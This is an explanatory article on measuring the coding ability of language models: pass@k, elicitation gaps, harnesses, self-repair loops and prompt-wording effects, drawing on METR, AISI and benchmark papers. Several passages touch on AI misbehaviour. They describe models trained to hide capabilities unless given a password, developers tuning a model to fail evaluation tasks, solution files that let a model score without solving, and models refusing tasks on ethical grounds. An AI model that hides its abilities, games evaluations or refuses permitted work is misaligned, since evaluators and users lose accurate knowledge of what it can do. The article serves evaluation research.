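# How prompts and self-debugging rounds change the measured coding ability of language models

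## How code benchmarks score a language model

A code benchmark is a fixed collection of programming problems with an automatic check on the answers. Researchers give each problem to a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives), run the code it writes, and report the percentage of problems for which the code passes the check. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between models.

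A model's percentage score on a code benchmark depends on both the model and the procedure used to test it. The same model may score higher with a clearer prompt or a chance to run and repair its code. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under one procedure and its highest score under any procedure in a stated set.

### One problem, from prompt to verdict

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems from OpenAI, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They had the problems written by hand because their models had trained on much of GitHub, a public code-hosting site that contains solutions to many existing exercises.

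In one of the easier problems, the model must write a function named `incr_list`. The prompt starts with `def incr_list(l: list):`, which gives the function's name and input. Next is a docstring, a short description at the top of a Python function. It describes a function that returns a list with every element increased by 1, and includes two examples, the first of which turns `[1, 2, 3]` into `[2, 3, 4]`. The prompt ends there, and the model continues the text. The single line `return [i + 1 for i in l]` is enough to complete the function.

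The model would otherwise keep writing more functions, so Chen and colleagues cut off its output where a new top-level statement begins, such as another `def` or `class`. An evaluation program then joins the prompt and the continuation and runs the code against the problem's tests in a sandbox, a sealed environment that protects the host computer from faulty or malicious code. Each test calls the function with an input whose correct output is known. For example, an empty list should return an empty list. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and the code must pass all of them. A function that correctly adds 1 to every element but never returns the list therefore fails.

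Running a model's code avoids a problem with the older method of comparing its text with a reference solution. Many different programs do the same job, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

The tests that decide the score are "hidden" only because the prompt leaves them out. HumanEval's tests have been public online since 2021. Each problem also has few tests, so some incorrect functions pass. HumanEval+, a later version, adds roughly 764 tests to each problem to catch subtler errors, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

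### Four benchmarks and where they stand

Strong models now solve nearly all of HumanEval, even with the extra tests in HumanEval+. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 95.24% on HumanEval+, averaged over five attempts per problem, which is equivalent to failing about eight of the 164 problems.

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) dates from the same summer. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) collected 974 short tasks from crowdworkers that an entry-level programmer should be able to solve. The median reference solution is five lines long. Each task has a description, usually one sentence, and three tests. In the original format, the prompt includes all three tests used for scoring and an instruction to satisfy them. A function could therefore pass by returning three memorized answers,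 but Austin and colleagues found that most solutions also passed further tests.

Results under the name MBPP are not always comparable. Some of the crowdworkers' descriptions were ambiguous, and Austin and colleagues also released 426 tasks that they had checked and edited by hand. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, used 257 problems from a cleaned subset and gave the models a function signature and a description for the first attempt. The task is harder when a model has to guess the expected output format from a one-line description than when it is given three worked tests.

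*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects programming contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records the date of each contest. The model receives the problem statement with a few example inputs and outputs, and its score depends on unseen tests, about 17 per problem. To avoid contamination, the presence of benchmark problems in a model's training data, an evaluator can use the dates to score a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ends. This works only as long as new problems are added. The latest release, version 6, stops at April 2025, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, points out that it has no uncontaminated portion left for models trained on later data. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard, dated September 1, 2026, with 90.52%.

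SWE-bench Verified is closer to a programmer's daily work. Its 500 tasks are real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, meaning a set of edits to the files. Two groups of tests, which the model can't access, then check the patch, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group passed on the old code and should still pass, which shows whether the patch has broken something else.

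Scores have risen quickly. When the original *SWE-bench* (2023) appeared, the best model resolved 1.96% of its 2,294 tasks. As of September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 leads Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) with 97.0% on the 500 tasks of the Verified set.

Vals AI, which runs benchmarks on many companies' models, has archived both leaderboards as saturated and no longer adds new models to them. OpenAI had already stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, mainly because of problems with the test. Its engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every leading model they probed could also reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. A successor is also close to saturation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a score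 of 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 on a revised set of 642 tasks.

Saturation limits how much improvement from prompts and repair any of these benchmarks can measure. A model that scores 97% can gain at most three more points. Experiments that track HumanEval or MBPP scores from round to round are therefore most useful with weaker or older models, and as demonstrations of how the measurement works.

### pass@1 and pass@k

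A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token according to the probabilities it assigns to the candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures it can write a correct function on one attempt and a wrong one on the next from the same prompt, so anyone reporting a score has to state how many attempts it covers.

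The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt. Its generalization, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. One could measure pass@5 by making exactly five attempts at each problem and checking for a success, but the result would jump about from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of attempts, n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

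$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick k of the n attempts, and the numerator counts the picks that contain only failures. Their ratio is the chance that a random pick of k attempts contains no correct solution, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one correct solution. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the success rate.

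Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and three are correct, so n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 5 there are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

Chen and colleagues show that using the observed success rate as the model's true rate gives results that are too low on average. Here, that shortcut gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, or 0.832. The observed rate is only an estimate from ten attempts, and because the curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises, errors in p lower the average result. The bias shrinks with more attempts, and Chen and colleagues used 200 per problem.

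Models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@5 scores. Suppose model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. A's pass@5 is also 50%, because extra attempts don't help it. B's chance of failing five times in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%, so its pass@5 is about 96.9%. B would also benefit from a second attempt even without information about what went wrong in the first, so improvement on a second attempt doesn't by itself show that a model "debugged" its code.

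Which model is more useful depends on who checks the answers. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best of k attempts. A programmer with a good set of tests can choose the same way. The relevant score is pass@1 for someone who has to accept the first answer, while someone who needs correct code every time needs the share of problems solved on all five attempts, which is 50% for A and 3.1% for B. Real models show a smaller gap between solving a problem at least once and solving it every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has a pass@5 of 96.95% on HumanEval+ but solves only 88.41% of the problems on all five attempts, according to *One Success Isn't Reliability*.

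### The choices in an evaluation protocol

The evaluation protocol is the full procedure for scoring a model. It includes the problems, the scoring rule, and at least nine other choices. The table lists those other choices with the settings Arimbur used in the main comparison of seven models.

| Choice | What it settles | Setting in Arimbur |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | How the prompt states the task and the form of the answer | Signature and description, with an instruction to return only Python code |
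| Examples | Whether solved problems come before the task | None |
| Reasoning instruction | Whether the prompt tells the model to reason in writing before it codes | None |
| Temperature | How much chance enters each token | 0 |
| Answer extraction | How a program finds the code in the reply | Remove reasoning text, take the marked code block, add the signature if only the function's body came back |
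| Feedback | What the model receives after a failure | Its failed code and the error message |
| Rounds | How many times it may repair the code | Up to four |
| Budget | The total allowance of attempts, tokens, time or money | Five attempts per problem, 15 seconds of running time per test |
| Stopping rule | When work on a problem ends | At the first version that passes all tests, or after the fourth repair |

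Some of these choices depend on each other. The best temperature depends on the number of attempts. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, and a hundred near-identical attempts are little more likely to include a correct program than one attempt is. Similarly, an instruction to return only code matters less if the program that extracts the code can find it in the middle of an explanation.

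Whether a budget is measured in tokens or dollars can also greatly change how two models compare. On Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are 0.6 points apart. Their token use differed modestly, at about 1.09 million per task for Claude Opus 5 and 764,000 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.10.

### Repair loops and harnesses

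Feedback, rounds and the stopping rule apply only when a model gets more than one try. In a repair loop, the first attempt, called round 0, works exactly as in the `incr_list` example. If all tests pass, the loop ends. Otherwise, the evaluation program builds a new prompt from the original problem, the failed code and the error message. The model writes a new version, and the program runs the tests again. Each cycle is a repair round. When the same model writes and repairs the code, researchers call the process self-debugging or self-repair.

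Suppose the first version of `incr_list` lacks its return statement. Python then returns `None`, the test that expected `[2, 3, 4]` fails, and the error goes into the next prompt. If the second version includes the missing line, the problem counts as unsolved at round 0 and solved at round 1. Because solved problems leave the loop, the running total of solved problems can never fall, so a rising curve partly results from this way of counting.

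The source of the error message makes a large difference. In Arimbur's loop, it comes from the same hidden tests that decide the score, so a failed attempt gives the model information from them, which is called oracle feedback. A stricter loop would use only the examples in the problem statement, or tests the model wrote itself, and keep the hidden tests for one final check.

Papers also use the name pass@1 for different measurements. Arimbur reports "cumulative pass@1" after up to five attempts, and Jain and colleagues use pass@1 for the score after a repair step in LiveCodeBench's self-repair task. Both papers define the term clearly, but neither score is comparable to a pass@1 from one attempt without feedback.

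In tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, the model has to search through a project, open files, edit them and run commands. The program that lets it do this is called the harness, or scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness and divides the harness into six parts. These control what information reaches the model, how much of the history stays in the prompt, what happens after each step, which actions are available, where files and notes persist, and how the system checks its results. A repair loop around a single function is a very small harness in this sense, with one action (writing a new version) and one check (running the tests).

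Vals AI deliberately uses a small standard harness, Mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score come mainly from the models. The harness gives every model a description of the task and a single tool, a command line. The leaderboard also has a few entries with other harnesses. GPT 5.5 scores 82.6% with Mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 76.2% with Factory, another company's agent.

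## What an elicitation gap is and why a baseline can understate capability

### The definition

Let S(M, e) be the score of model M under evaluation protocol e. One protocol, b, serves as the baseline, usually a plain prompt and a single attempt. For a stated set E of protocols and a budget B, the elicitation gap is

$$G = \max_{e \in E,\; \mathrm{cost}(e) \le B} S(M, e) \; - \; S(M, b)$$

The first term is the highest score that any protocol in the set reaches within the budget. If the set includes the baseline, the gap is never below zero. Adding protocols or raising the budget can widen the gap but can't shrink it.

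In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five inexpensive models on 100 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. In the baseline, a model submitted one program, which it could first run on the examples in the problem statement. In the second protocol, it wrote two programs, and a simple rule kept the one that passed more of those examples. In the third, it wrote three programs, read them all and picked one. The output cap was twice the baseline's in the second protocol and four times the baseline's in the third. The table gives the number of problems solved.

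| Model | One program | Two programs, examples decide | Three programs, model decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99 | 99 | 96 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91 | 97 | 69 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 87 | 91 | 81 | 4 |
| GLM-5 | 66 | 81 | 55 | 15 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76 | 82 | 75 | 6 |

GLM-5 has a gap of 15 points here, but its gap would be zero if the set contained only the first and third protocols, because the third lowered its score. Every gap would be zero at a budget that allows only one program. Qwen3-Next-80B's lead over GLM-5 also shrinks from ten problems at the baseline to one when each model uses its best protocol. Each model ran only once per problem and protocol, so chance could account for some of the smaller gaps.

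Yang and colleagues write the score as a function of the model, the protocol, the tasks, the information the model can see, the environment, the harness and the budget. They treat the result as an estimate for that configuration, not as an intrinsic property of the model. The same function can be written as S(M, e), where M is the model and e is everything else.

An elicitation gap can only be measured against a stated set of protocols. If any protocol were allowed, one could paste the correct program into the prompt. Any model that can copy text would then score 100%, and its gap would be 100 minus its baseline score, whatever its ability. An unlimited sampling budget causes a similar problem, because a model that samples at random will eventually write a correct program by luck. If the hidden tests are used to select the successes, pass@k climbs towards 100% as k grows.

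The token budget also matters at realistic sizes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. This minimum tended to be higher for tasks that take humans longer, though with a lot of variation. A fixed budget that is generous for short tasks can therefore be too small for long ones, and an agent that runs out of tokens gets the same score of zero as one that lacks the ability to solve the task.

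The choice of baseline affects the gap just as much. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared harnesses in 2026 using results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their baseline was a general-purpose harness, and they note that many of the alternatives would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. They also found that switching harnesses on the same benchmark improved some models' results and hurt others', so the best protocol in a set has to be found separately for each model.

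### Four premises

A higher score under another protocol doesn't by itself prove that the baseline understates what a model can do. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The model's score depends on the protocol.
2. Another protocol gives a higher score than the baseline.
3. That protocol does not supply the answer.
4. The people whom the capability claim concerns could use that protocol.

If all four hold, the baseline understates what those people could get from the model.

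Two replays that Yang and colleagues ran on the programs saved from their third protocol directly support the first premise. The models wrote no new code for either replay. Each of the five models had written three programs for each of the 100 problems, and their own picks gave 376 correct submissions out of 500 (75.2%). Keeping the first available program whenever a model failed to name a usable one raised the total to 437. Ignoring the models' picks and choosing by the examples in the problem statement raised it to 453 (90.6%).

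A strong model's score can also depend heavily on the protocol. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a preregistered prediction that only cheap models have this weakness and that strong models do well under any sensible protocol. GAIA is a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted its two easier levels in three harnesses: a simple loop of reasoning and action; a team of planner, actor and rater; and a written plan followed by its execution. GPT-5.5 fitted the prediction, with only 4 points between its best and worst harness on the easier level and 6 on the harder one. But Claude Opus 4.7's scores on the harder level differed by 28 points, the largest difference in the study.

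The 28-point difference leaves out runs spoiled by a software defect. Counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two harnesses, so part of the effect may come from the tools. Still, both differences are well above GPT-5.5's, and sensitivity to the harness did not fall steadily as models got better. The first premise can be almost false for one strong model and clearly true for another, so someone has to measure it each time.

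The second premise is easy to satisfy by luck, because anyone who tries enough protocols will find one that beats the baseline. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on the original wording of each question with the share of questions it gets right under at least one rewording. That share is substantially higher than the original accuracy, especially for models of middling ability, which the paper interprets as a sign that models often have knowledge that a given phrasing fails to bring out. That may be true, but guessing would also produce a difference, as repeated attempts did for model B in the earlier pass@5 example. Picking the best wording for each question also requires the answer key, which nobody has in real use.

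A fair comparison uses the same prompt wording for every question, fixed before the final test on problems that weren't used to choose it. If the score is still higher, the gain is much harder to attribute to luck.

The higher score may also come from using more computation. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex stops to report a difficulty and then continues. In every comparison on two puzzle benchmarks, the agent used more tokens with this harness than with the baseline. On one of the benchmarks, the harnesses ranked in the same order by average score and by average cost. The extra computation plausibly caused the gains, but the paper doesn't treat this as proven, because an agent that gets further in a puzzle also has more to work on. This doesn't refute the second premise, but a gap measured at four times the baseline's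 cost is a different quantity from a gap at equal cost, so a report of either has to include the budget.

### Help that supplies the answer

The third premise is the hardest to defend, because every better protocol adds something that the baseline lacked. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model can be capable of every step in a harness and still be unable to represent the computation that the steps perform together. In experiments with nested parentheses and the puzzle game Sokoban, a model trained to do the harness's work by itself still performed worse than a model with the harness. More training data, different data and more training iterations did not close this gap in the settings tested. If the harness contributes computation that the model can't do, a higher score in the harness seems to be weak evidence about the model.

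I think the right reply is to concede this and change what the claim is about.

The ability then belongs to the model and its harness together, and the third premise requires only that the harness not contain the answer. A program that calls a model fifty times and saves notes between calls adds organisation and memory, but it contains no information about which code will pass the tests for a particular problem.

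Evaluators can check whether someone could have written the help without knowing the answer to the problem. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made a similar distinction in guidelines from March 2024. If a model fails because it lacks a fact that would be useful in every prompt, such as the current date or how its tools work, the evaluator should supply that fact. But a model that needs a hint useful for only one task has a real limitation.

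The clearest case of hidden ability is artificial. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide certain capabilities unless the prompt contained a password. The password carries no information about any problem, so any ability it unlocks must already have been in the model. With most real protocol changes, it is harder to separate the model's existing ability from information supplied by the change. Five kinds of help with the `incr_list` problem, which calls for a function that adds 1 to every element of a list, show where this difficulty starts.

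Clearer wording can remove a misunderstanding while leaving the programming to the model. For example, a prompt might add that the function must return the new list, not print it. But on a harder task, a "clarification" that describes the algorithm goes too far, because it solves part of the problem for the model.

A worked example that solves an unrelated problem, such as reversing a string, shows the model what form the answer should take. A solved function that adds 2 to every element would leave the model only one digit to change. Only the first example meets the third premise, even though a description of the protocol would count both as "one worked example".

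A Python interpreter runs whatever code the model writes and contains nothing about `incr_list`. It does add abilities, since a model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can run a line of code to get the product. A score with the interpreter is therefore poor evidence of how well the model does arithmetic unaided, but good evidence of how well it programs, since people also program with an interpreter.

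An error message from the hidden tests is a form of oracle feedback, and how much it reveals depends on what it contains. If it includes the expected output, such as `[2, 3, 4]`, the model may use that to find a missing return statement, or it could write a function that returns `[2, 3, 4]` for that one input. Either way, the model has received a correct output for the problem it is about to be scored on.

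If a model passes a test after reading the solution, the result shows only that it can copy. The solution can also be exposed by accident. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists solution files left in the test environment among the loopholes that let a model score highly without solving the task.

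The important distinction is whether the help a model gets depends on the answers. An evaluator can provide general wording, an unrelated example and an interpreter without looking at the answers, but a hidden-test error message and the solution both depend on them.

### Who could use the better protocol

Under the fourth premise, the gap depends on who is using the model. A protocol that runs tests to choose among several programs doesn't help someone who has no tests and accepts the first reply. The baseline may be the right measure for that person, so it doesn't follow that it understates capability.

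AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* applies the same idea to malicious users, who differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, whether they know enough to write good prompts and judge the output, and how much computing power they can afford. A well-funded group may be able to run a harness with many cooperating copies of a model when an individual could not.

Nobody knows in advance what methods users will find, so a set of protocols based on current practice could miss a more effective one discovered later. METR notes that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools might achieve once a model is widely used, and that anyone who steals a model can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further on chosen examples. The best score found is therefore a lower bound on what people could get from the model. It can show that a baseline is too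 low, but showing that a model cannot do something takes much more evidence.

### Which failures an evaluator should fix

Nobody can try every protocol, so an evaluator needs a way to decide which failures deserve more work. METR's guidelines recommend starting with basic elicitation, which includes training the model to follow instructions and giving it suitable tools. The evaluator then reads the remaining failures and sorts them into three kinds.

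Spurious failures have little to do with the ability under test, and a small fix that works for nearly all tasks removes them. For example, the harness may cut off the end of the instructions, the scoring program may reject a correct answer, or the model may refuse the task on ethical grounds. A failure is also spurious if the model submits its code without checking it and with most of its token budget unspent, because a reminder to check could solve the problem. The evaluator should fix every spurious failure, even one that first appears in the final test. The evaluator can repair the fault and run the task again, correct the one mistake and let the model continue, or count the run as a success.

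Real failures have no obvious fix. For example, the model may misunderstand a difficult technical concept or lose track of information from earlier in a long task. The evaluator should make an honest attempt to reduce these failures on a separate set of development tasks, but should still count any in the final test as failures.

Tradeoffs are failures that are easy to fix for one task, but the fix may hurt performance on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would cause errors on other tasks. METR allows evaluators either to fix these failures in the final test, as if they were spurious, or to work on them using the development tasks and then accept whatever failures remain.

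Sorting the failures takes a lot of judgment, which matters because a failed run can be counted as a success. METR offers some tests for whether the model's habits are to blame. An attentive person without expert knowledge should be able to spot and correct the failure, and it should recur in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that a task is easier than it is. But METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or tested experimentally whether the three kinds are distinct and behave as described. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

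### METR's GPT-4 experiment

Also in March 2024, METR published an experiment on how much elicitation adds in practice. The models are long out of date, but the experiment separates two sources of improvement that most comparisons mix together. One is post-training, the developer's training after the model has learned to predict text, and the other is an outside team's work on the harness.

The test had 195 tasks in 12 groups, none of which METR had used to develop its agents. The tasks included solving programming puzzles, building small web servers, repairing broken servers, answering science questions and making rough numerical estimates. Coding and computer systems made up a little over a third of the total weight. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task. METR intended this to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need, and success rates had levelled off by that point.

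Before post-training, GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks in a basic harness that could run Python and shell commands. METR gave this version an example of how an agent behaves because it had not been trained to follow instructions. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% in the same harness. METR then added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. Its most elaborate agent, in which the model proposed eight actions at every step and a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among them, solved 38%. The 30% and 38% figures each have a margin of error of about 6 points, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

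The elicitation gap is 33 points if the baseline is the raw model in the basic harness. If the baseline is the released model, the gap is 8 points, though it might be zero. Most of the larger gap came from training a text predictor to follow instructions and use tools, which improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. After that training, considerable further effort added little. Two publicly available agents, AutoGPT and a version of the reason-and-act loop, did noticeably worse than METR's basic harness with the same model.

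The numbers could be too high or too low. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably made the first gap look too large. It had also checked that an agent could solve at least a few tasks in some of the groups, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents of that level. On the other hand, METR couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 freely and left out many known techniques. It excluded agents such as Reflexion and Language Agent Tree Search because they rely on feedback from repeated submissions, which the tasks did not allow. The experiment does not estimate how much repair rounds with such feedback would add.

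METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found little difference between competent harnesses. It measured the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a simple loop, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results. GPT-5 in Codex beat METR's harness in only 14.5% of resamplings. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

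Better elicitation can still raise a model's score substantially after post-training. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a released and fully trained model, scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. Gaps seem to be small when the baseline already has good tools, clear instructions and enough tokens, and large when one of these is missing. An evaluator can't tell from the baseline score alone whether the gap is small or large.

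### Gains expressed as training compute

A gain of ten points on one benchmark may be much harder to achieve than ten points on another. To compare them, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted gains into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with the improvement in place. Then estimate the compute C′ that a model of the same family would need to reach that score without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is

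$$\frac{C'}{C}$$

A value of 5 means that the improvement raises the benchmark score as much as training with five times the compute would.

On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with Language Agent Tree Search outperformed GPT-4 with a few solved examples in the prompt. The search tries out programs and uses the results to decide which ones to develop further. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train, so the search improved GPT-3.5's score by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. It also made each answer about 80 times as expensive to produce. Because the method relies on feedback from repeated submissions, some of the gain may come from that feedback rather than from ability the model already had.

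Most of the surveyed improvements had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. AISI gives a range of 5 to 20 for elicitation techniques in general, but individual estimates vary far more widely. For example, fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 when human judges rated how well it followed them, which is what the training had optimised, but no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

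Davidson and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their measure. They worked from other researchers' published results, often with only two or three model sizes to compare. A huge gain can mean that the improvement is very good, or just that extra training does little for that benchmark. If no unaided model can do the task at all, as with browsing the web, the ratio has no meaning. Their estimates for step-by-step reasoning were also much lower when they used data from a different family of models. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to extend the estimates into a trend over time but concluded that the data were insufficient and new experiments were necessary. The figures are best read as rough evidence that cheap changes after training can matter a lot, at least for the models of 2023.

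Cost at equal accuracy is a more direct comparison for someone who pays for each answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching from a general harness to a specialised one could make it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy in the most extreme cases. They estimate that prices fall tenfold per year, so this saving is roughly equal to two years of falling prices. The specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks, so the saving might not carry over to other work.

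### How far elicitation should go

In 2024, METR wanted a score to represent everything a model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, because it was concerned about danger. People might fine-tune a stolen model, and a developer might adjust a model to fail an evaluation's specific tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. On this view, an evaluator should use the best available version of the model and harness, and add a safety margin for improvements that others could make later.

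The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines elicitation more broadly, as work to unlock or enhance a trained model's abilities in order to measure them at a level relevant to the evaluation's purpose. That level can be below the model's upper limit. For example, an evaluator who wants to know how a model performs in a customer's application should imitate its prompts and conditions. The network still considers elicitation necessary in that case, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. It also warns against adapting the protocol so closely to the test problems that the score comes out too high.

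The two aims call for different sets of protocols, so they can produce different gaps for the same model. Gundlach and colleagues similarly advise leaderboard designers to measure typical performance with the harness that people will actually deploy, and maximum performance by taking the best result from several harnesses. Vals AI uses a standard harness for a third purpose, to compare models under the same conditions.

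GLM-5's results on the 100 contest problems show how much this choice can matter. A company whose product submits the first program the model writes should expect a score near the 66% baseline. If the company can pay to generate two programs and has examples to test them on, 81% is the better estimate, and the baseline understates what the model can do by 15 points.

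## How the task prompt and the reading of the answer change the score

A new prompt often changes several things at once. Someone who rewrites a benchmark's instructions may also add detail, include an example, ask for an explanation and say where the code should go. If the score then rises by five points, nobody can tell which change raised it or whether the new prompt contained information the old one lacked.

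### Five changes to a prompt

The term "prompt design" covers at least five different changes. The table shows them for a task that asks for a function to find the median of a list.

| Change | Example | What it could change in the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording with the same meaning | "Return the median of the list" becomes "Find the list's median and return it" | Which patterns from training the text brings up |
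| More detail in the specification | "If the length is even, return the mean of the two middle values" | Which of several reasonable functions the model writes |
| Worked examples | A solved problem about counting vowels | The layout of the answer, and sometimes the method |
| Instruction to reason first | "Explain your approach before you write the code" | How much the model works out before its first line of code |
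| Required output format | "Return only the function, in one code block" | Whether a program can find the code, and whether the model has room to reason |

Adding detail to a prompt changes the task. If the prompt doesn't say what to return for a list of even length, for example, the model has to guess which answer the tests expect, and a good programmer could guess wrong too. Including tests in the prompt also adds detail, because they state what the function must return. Rewording a prompt without adding or removing detail leaves the task the same, so any effect on the score comes from how the model processes text or how the evaluation program reads the reply.

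An instruction to reason can help even though it contains no information about the task, because each token a model writes depends on the text before it, and a written plan gives the model intermediate results to work from. A strict output format can cancel this benefit. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) told models to write only the body of the function, and Arimbur also asked for only code. With such a prompt, a model that doesn't reason before it replies can plan only in the code's comments.

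The prompt in a repair round can vary in the same five ways.

### Rewording with the same meaning

Pan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation*, measured how scores change when only the prompt's wording and layout change. They used eight tasks from three code benchmarks. The tasks ask models to predict the input or output of a Python function, write tests, or detect defects in Java code. The researchers split each task's template, the fixed text that surrounds every problem, into instructions, section labels, brackets and separators. GPT-4o then made small changes to these parts, usually four or five per template. An automatic filter rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning too much, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. They tested ten open models with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters on 100 templates per task, including the original.

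Some tiny edits to the prompt had large effects. Putting the label "Program under test:" in capital letters raised CodeGemma-7B's score on a test-writing task from 0.25 to 0.38. Changing "Your test method should begin with:" to "Initiate your test method with:" lowered CodeLlama-13B's score from 0.78 to 0.46 but raised Mistral-7B's from 0.50 to 0.55.

Those are the most striking cases, and the overall figures are harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues call the variation substantial if the original template's score is more than one standard deviation from the average over all templates, which was true of 24% of the 80 combinations of model and task. But this criterion doesn't depend on how widely the scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a template picked at random will be that far from the average about 32% of the time, even if all 100 scores are within a point of each other.

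Their other measure is the improvement from the original template to the best one, which exceeded 10% of the original score in 39% of combinations. Some of this improvement is luck, because the best template was chosen from 99 alternatives, but not all of it is. When the researchers repeated the experiment on predicting a function's output five times at each of five temperatures, the template had a statistically significant effect for all ten models, though temperature had a larger effect.

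The ranking of the ten models was fairly stable across prompt templates, except on defect detection. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, is 1 when the models are in the same order under every template and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.83 and 0.94 on seven tasks and 0.30 on defect detection. Closely related models changed places more often. For the three sizes of CodeLlama, W was only 0.49 on writing tests from issue reports and 0.01 on defect detection.

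A template that suits one model seldom suits another, so an evaluator can't solve this by finding one better template. Pan and colleagues listed the ten best templates for each model. For each pair of models, they then divided the number of templates on both lists by the number on either list. The average was between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the task. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 100 templates would give about 0.05, so knowing the best templates for one model was little help in choosing templates for another.

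The scores of more capable models may depend less on the prompt template. In a smaller test, the researchers tried ten templates on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. On six of the eight tasks, the best template improved a model's score by at most about 4%. On the other two, defect detection and writing tests from issue reports, it improved scores by 8% to 116%.

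Pan and colleagues left out HumanEval and MBPP because the prompts in these benchmarks are so simple that there is little to change. In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) used HumanEval and varied the tone of the request. They rewrote each problem as programmers with different personalities might phrase it in eight moods, including calm, tired and frustrated, but kept the function signatures. This produced 14,760 variants, and each of 14 models wrote 16 programs per variant.

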